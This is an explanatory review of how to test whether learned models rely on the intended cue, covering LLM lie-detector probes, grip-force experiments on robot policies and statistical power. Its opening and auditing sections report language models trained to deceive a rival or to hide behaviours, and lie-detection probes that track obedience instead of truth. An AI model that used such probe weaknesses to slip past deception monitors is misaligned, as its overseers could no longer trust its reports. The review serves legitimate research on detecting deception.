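In one well-documented case, probes trained on language models relied on the wrong cue. Several groups had trained linear probes to detect when a language model states something false. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight of these methods in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They suspected that some of the probes detected whether the model had followed instructions, because honest and obedient answers often coincided in the training data.

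The researchers reversed the usual link between truth and obedience by comparing true answers that break an instruction with false answers that follow it. In one example, the model has to work out 7 + 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appears in round brackets, and a wrong answer, 11, appears in square ones. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a true answer above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On Llama 3.3, all but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, so they usually ranked the obedient falsehood as more truthful. One of these low-scoring probes had scored 0.91 at separating the model's ordinary true answers from false ones it gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther. The exception scored 0.96, but it ranked answers backwards on some of the other tests.

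Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included cases where following the instruction meant answering falsely. It scored 1.00 on the brackets test, as expected from its training. The more informative result is that it scored 0.98 when true and false answers both followed the same role-play instruction, compared with 0.90 for the best earlier probe.

Even passing tests for several known correlates may not be enough. On another language model, Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 on the role-play answers, so it must have been relying on something nobody had identified.

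*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied a case much like the cups. A language model had to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could have learned to read either. In a model trained to deceive rivals, this probe scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, almost exactly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

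The model therefore still had the information, although the first probe's score could have suggested otherwise. The second probe also trained on about twice as many examples, so separating the two labels may not explain all of the improvement.

Jayabahu also found that retraining a probe for each condition can be misleading. For one wording of the instructions, a probe retrained on that wording scored 0.080, while a probe trained on another wording and kept fixed scored 0.986. To compare a robot policy's activations before and after a change in mass, researchers should therefore train one probe on data where mass and appearance vary independently, then use it unchanged in both conditions.

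### Testing the grip on a sealed carton

Suppose a team wants to know whether a policy adjusts its grip to the weight of a sealed carton. In training, the light cartons weighed 30 grams and had white labels, and the heavy ones weighed 300 grams and had red labels. The demonstrators pressed with 1 newton per finger on the light cartons and 4 newtons on the heavy ones, which is enough to hold each kind if the coefficient of friction is 0.5. The gripper has soft fingers, and the policy receives the last half-second of images.

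The team first checks whether the policy's inputs contain enough information to predict the weight. It trains a separate network to predict the weight from the same inputs, at the same resolution and over the same half-second. The cartons have identical labels, so the network should do no better than chance before contact. If it can predict the weight during the lift, the inputs contain the information, probably in the sag of the fingers. Without this step, the team might blame the policy's training when the camera images lacked the necessary information. If the separate network also fails, the inputs may still contain the information, because a better network might succeed.

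The team probes activations from lifts of one carton, filled to many levels and labelled at random, and compares the probe's predictions with a constant guess of the average weight. This keeps the team from concluding that a policy represents weight when it represents only the kind of object or the label. Zhang and colleagues' RoboTwin-Phys dataset allows a similar test in simulation because it gives the true values of all 13 physical attributes for each of more than 5,000 demonstrations.

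The team now varies the weight and the label separately by running the policy on all four combinations. The table shows the force per finger, in newtons, that three hypothetical policies would settle on during the lift.

| Carton | Always grips firmly | Follows the label | Responds to the load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, white label | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy, red label | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Light, red label | 4 | 4 | 1 |
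| Heavy, white label | 4 | 1 | 4 |

If the training data contains only cartons whose labels match their weight, a policy that follows the label behaves the same on those cartons as one that responds to the load. Testing a policy on cartons with mismatched labels keeps researchers from concluding that it uses weight when it uses the label.

A policy that responds to the load may still start with the wrong grip, so the team should record the first grip separately from the later one. Only the later grip can show a response to this carton's weight.

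**Measure force as well as success.** If 4 newtons does not crush the cartons, the policy that always grips firmly and the one that responds to the load both lift all four. Their success rates are the same, just as Sarusi's robot hand held every cup at two very different grip forces. To tell them apart, the team can put force sensors in the fingertips and record the readings without giving them to the policy. The effect of weight is the average force on heavy cartons minus the average on light ones:

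Effect of weight = ½[(F_heavy,red − F_light,red) + (F_heavy,white − F_light,white)]

The difference is 3 newtons for the policy that responds to the load and zero for the other two. The same calculation for the label gives 3 newtons for the policy that follows the label and zero for the others. Xu's ratio R shows only how much the actions changed, while these differences also show the direction. This step prevents the mistake of treating success at every weight as proof that a policy adapts to weight.

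**The team should repeat the test under new conditions**, because a policy could pass so far by distinguishing only "light" from "heavy". A policy that can only choose between 1 and 4 newtons would always drop a 600-gram carton, which needs at least 5.9 newtons per finger. It would also drop a 150-gram carton, which needs 1.5 newtons, whenever it treated that carton as light. The team should also change the friction, the lighting and the type of carton, and repeat the tests on policies trained with other random seeds, to avoid mistaking a lucky result under one set of conditions for a general ability. Before each new test, the team should confirm that a scripted grip can lift the carton without crushing it, as Zhang and colleagues did when they used an expert planner to exclude impossible conditions.

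Changing the stiffness of the fingers can show which visible cue the policy uses. Fingers twice as stiff would sag as much under a 300-gram carton as the original fingers did under a 150-gram one. A policy that judges weight by the sag would then grip the heavier carton too gently. That would show that the policy responds to a real effect of weight, but one that indicates the right weight only for the original fingers.

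### How many trials are enough?

Many robot experiments are too small to detect even large changes in success. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of trials with light cartons and 60% with heavy ones, with n independent trials in each condition. The standard error of the difference, in other words how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.8 × 0.2/n + 0.6 × 0.4/n) = √(0.4/n)

Researchers usually treat a difference as unlikely to be due to chance if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The last column of the table gives the approximate probability that an experiment would meet this standard if the true success rates were 80% and 60%.

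| Trials per condition | Standard error | Size of the 20-point fall | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16.3 points | 1.2 standard errors | 23% |
| 50 | 8.9 points | 2.2 standard errors | 61% |
| 100 | 6.3 points | 3.2 standard errors | 89% |

With 15 trials per condition, a team would miss a real 20-point fall in success rate about three times in four. With 50 trials per condition, an observed fall of exactly 20 points would just be statistically significant, but the team would still often miss a real fall of that size.

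In the throwing test by Vo and colleagues, ForceVLA succeeded in 58% of 50 throws with the uniform cube and 40% of 50 with the light one. They attribute the lower success rate to slipping and to the light cube's greater sensitivity to release speed. The difference is 1.8 standard errors, so it could also be due to chance.

Smaller differences in success rate take many more trials to detect. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 independent trials per policy. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends running at least 100 trials of a task before drawing conclusions about it.

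Matching the trials can reduce the number needed. The team can lift a light and a heavy carton from the same starting position and compare the results pair by pair, which removes differences caused by the position. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, reports that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference at the usual standard. Without matching, the formula above implies about 80 trials per condition. The exact reduction depends on how often the two results in a pair differ.

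The same review warns that support for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested rather than the number of trials. A hundred lifts of one carton show little about how the policy handles other cartons, and repeated tests of one trained policy show little about how a policy trained with another random seed would perform.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) finds that measures more detailed than success or failure can reduce the number of trials needed to compare policies. Force is one such measure. Suppose a policy grips heavy cartons 0.5 newtons harder than light ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 newtons between trials. With 15 lifts per condition, the standard error of the difference is 0.18 newtons, so the difference is 2.7 standard errors. That would probably be enough lifts to detect the change in grip, but usually too few to detect a 20-percentage-point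 fall in success rate.

### Is behaviour enough, or do testers need the activations?

Four of the five steps need only the robot, the cartons and suitable sensors. Chen and colleagues see this as an advantage of their test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), about safety audits of AI models, similarly argues that behaviour should be the main evidence. Safety claims are about what a model does, and outside auditors can usually observe this, but they need a developer's cooperation to see activations.

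Access to activations also does not guarantee better results. *AuditBench* (2026) had an AI agent investigate language models trained to have hidden behaviours. The best tools that used only the models' inputs and outputs beat every tool that used activations. On one group of models, though, the tools that used activations raised the agent's success rate, on average, from 40.2% with ordinary chat alone to 46.9%.

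Any set of behavioural tests is finite, and *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour in every test. For example, two policies could grip every tested carton identically, one because it responds to the load and the other because it responds to a cue that the team did not think to vary. The paper suggests that access to internal states could rule out some of these explanations, but does not claim that this would solve the problem.

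Access to a model's internals can help find problems in its behaviour. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) edited models' activations and found substantial bias in their decisions where ordinary tests of inputs and outputs had found little. A different behavioural test, with better-chosen inputs, then supported the finding.

Behavioural tests should come first for grip force. A team can refill a carton in a minute and measure the resulting force to see directly whether the policy adapts to weight. Probing the activations would currently be less informative, because no existing probe of a vision-language-action model gives a useful estimate of contact force.

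Activations are more useful for explaining a failure. If the weight is visible in the inputs and a probe finds it in the activations, but the grip never changes, the team should look at how the policy turns that information into actions. If the probe finds nothing, the team should look first at how the policy processes images. Activations can also suggest correlates of weight to test, for example when the probe's prediction changes though only the label has changed.

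Grant and colleagues apply a similar rule to their own work, counting an internal feature as a mechanism only if changing it has the expected effect when the robot carries out the task. The team would still have to refill the carton and see whether the grip changes the same way it did after the edit.
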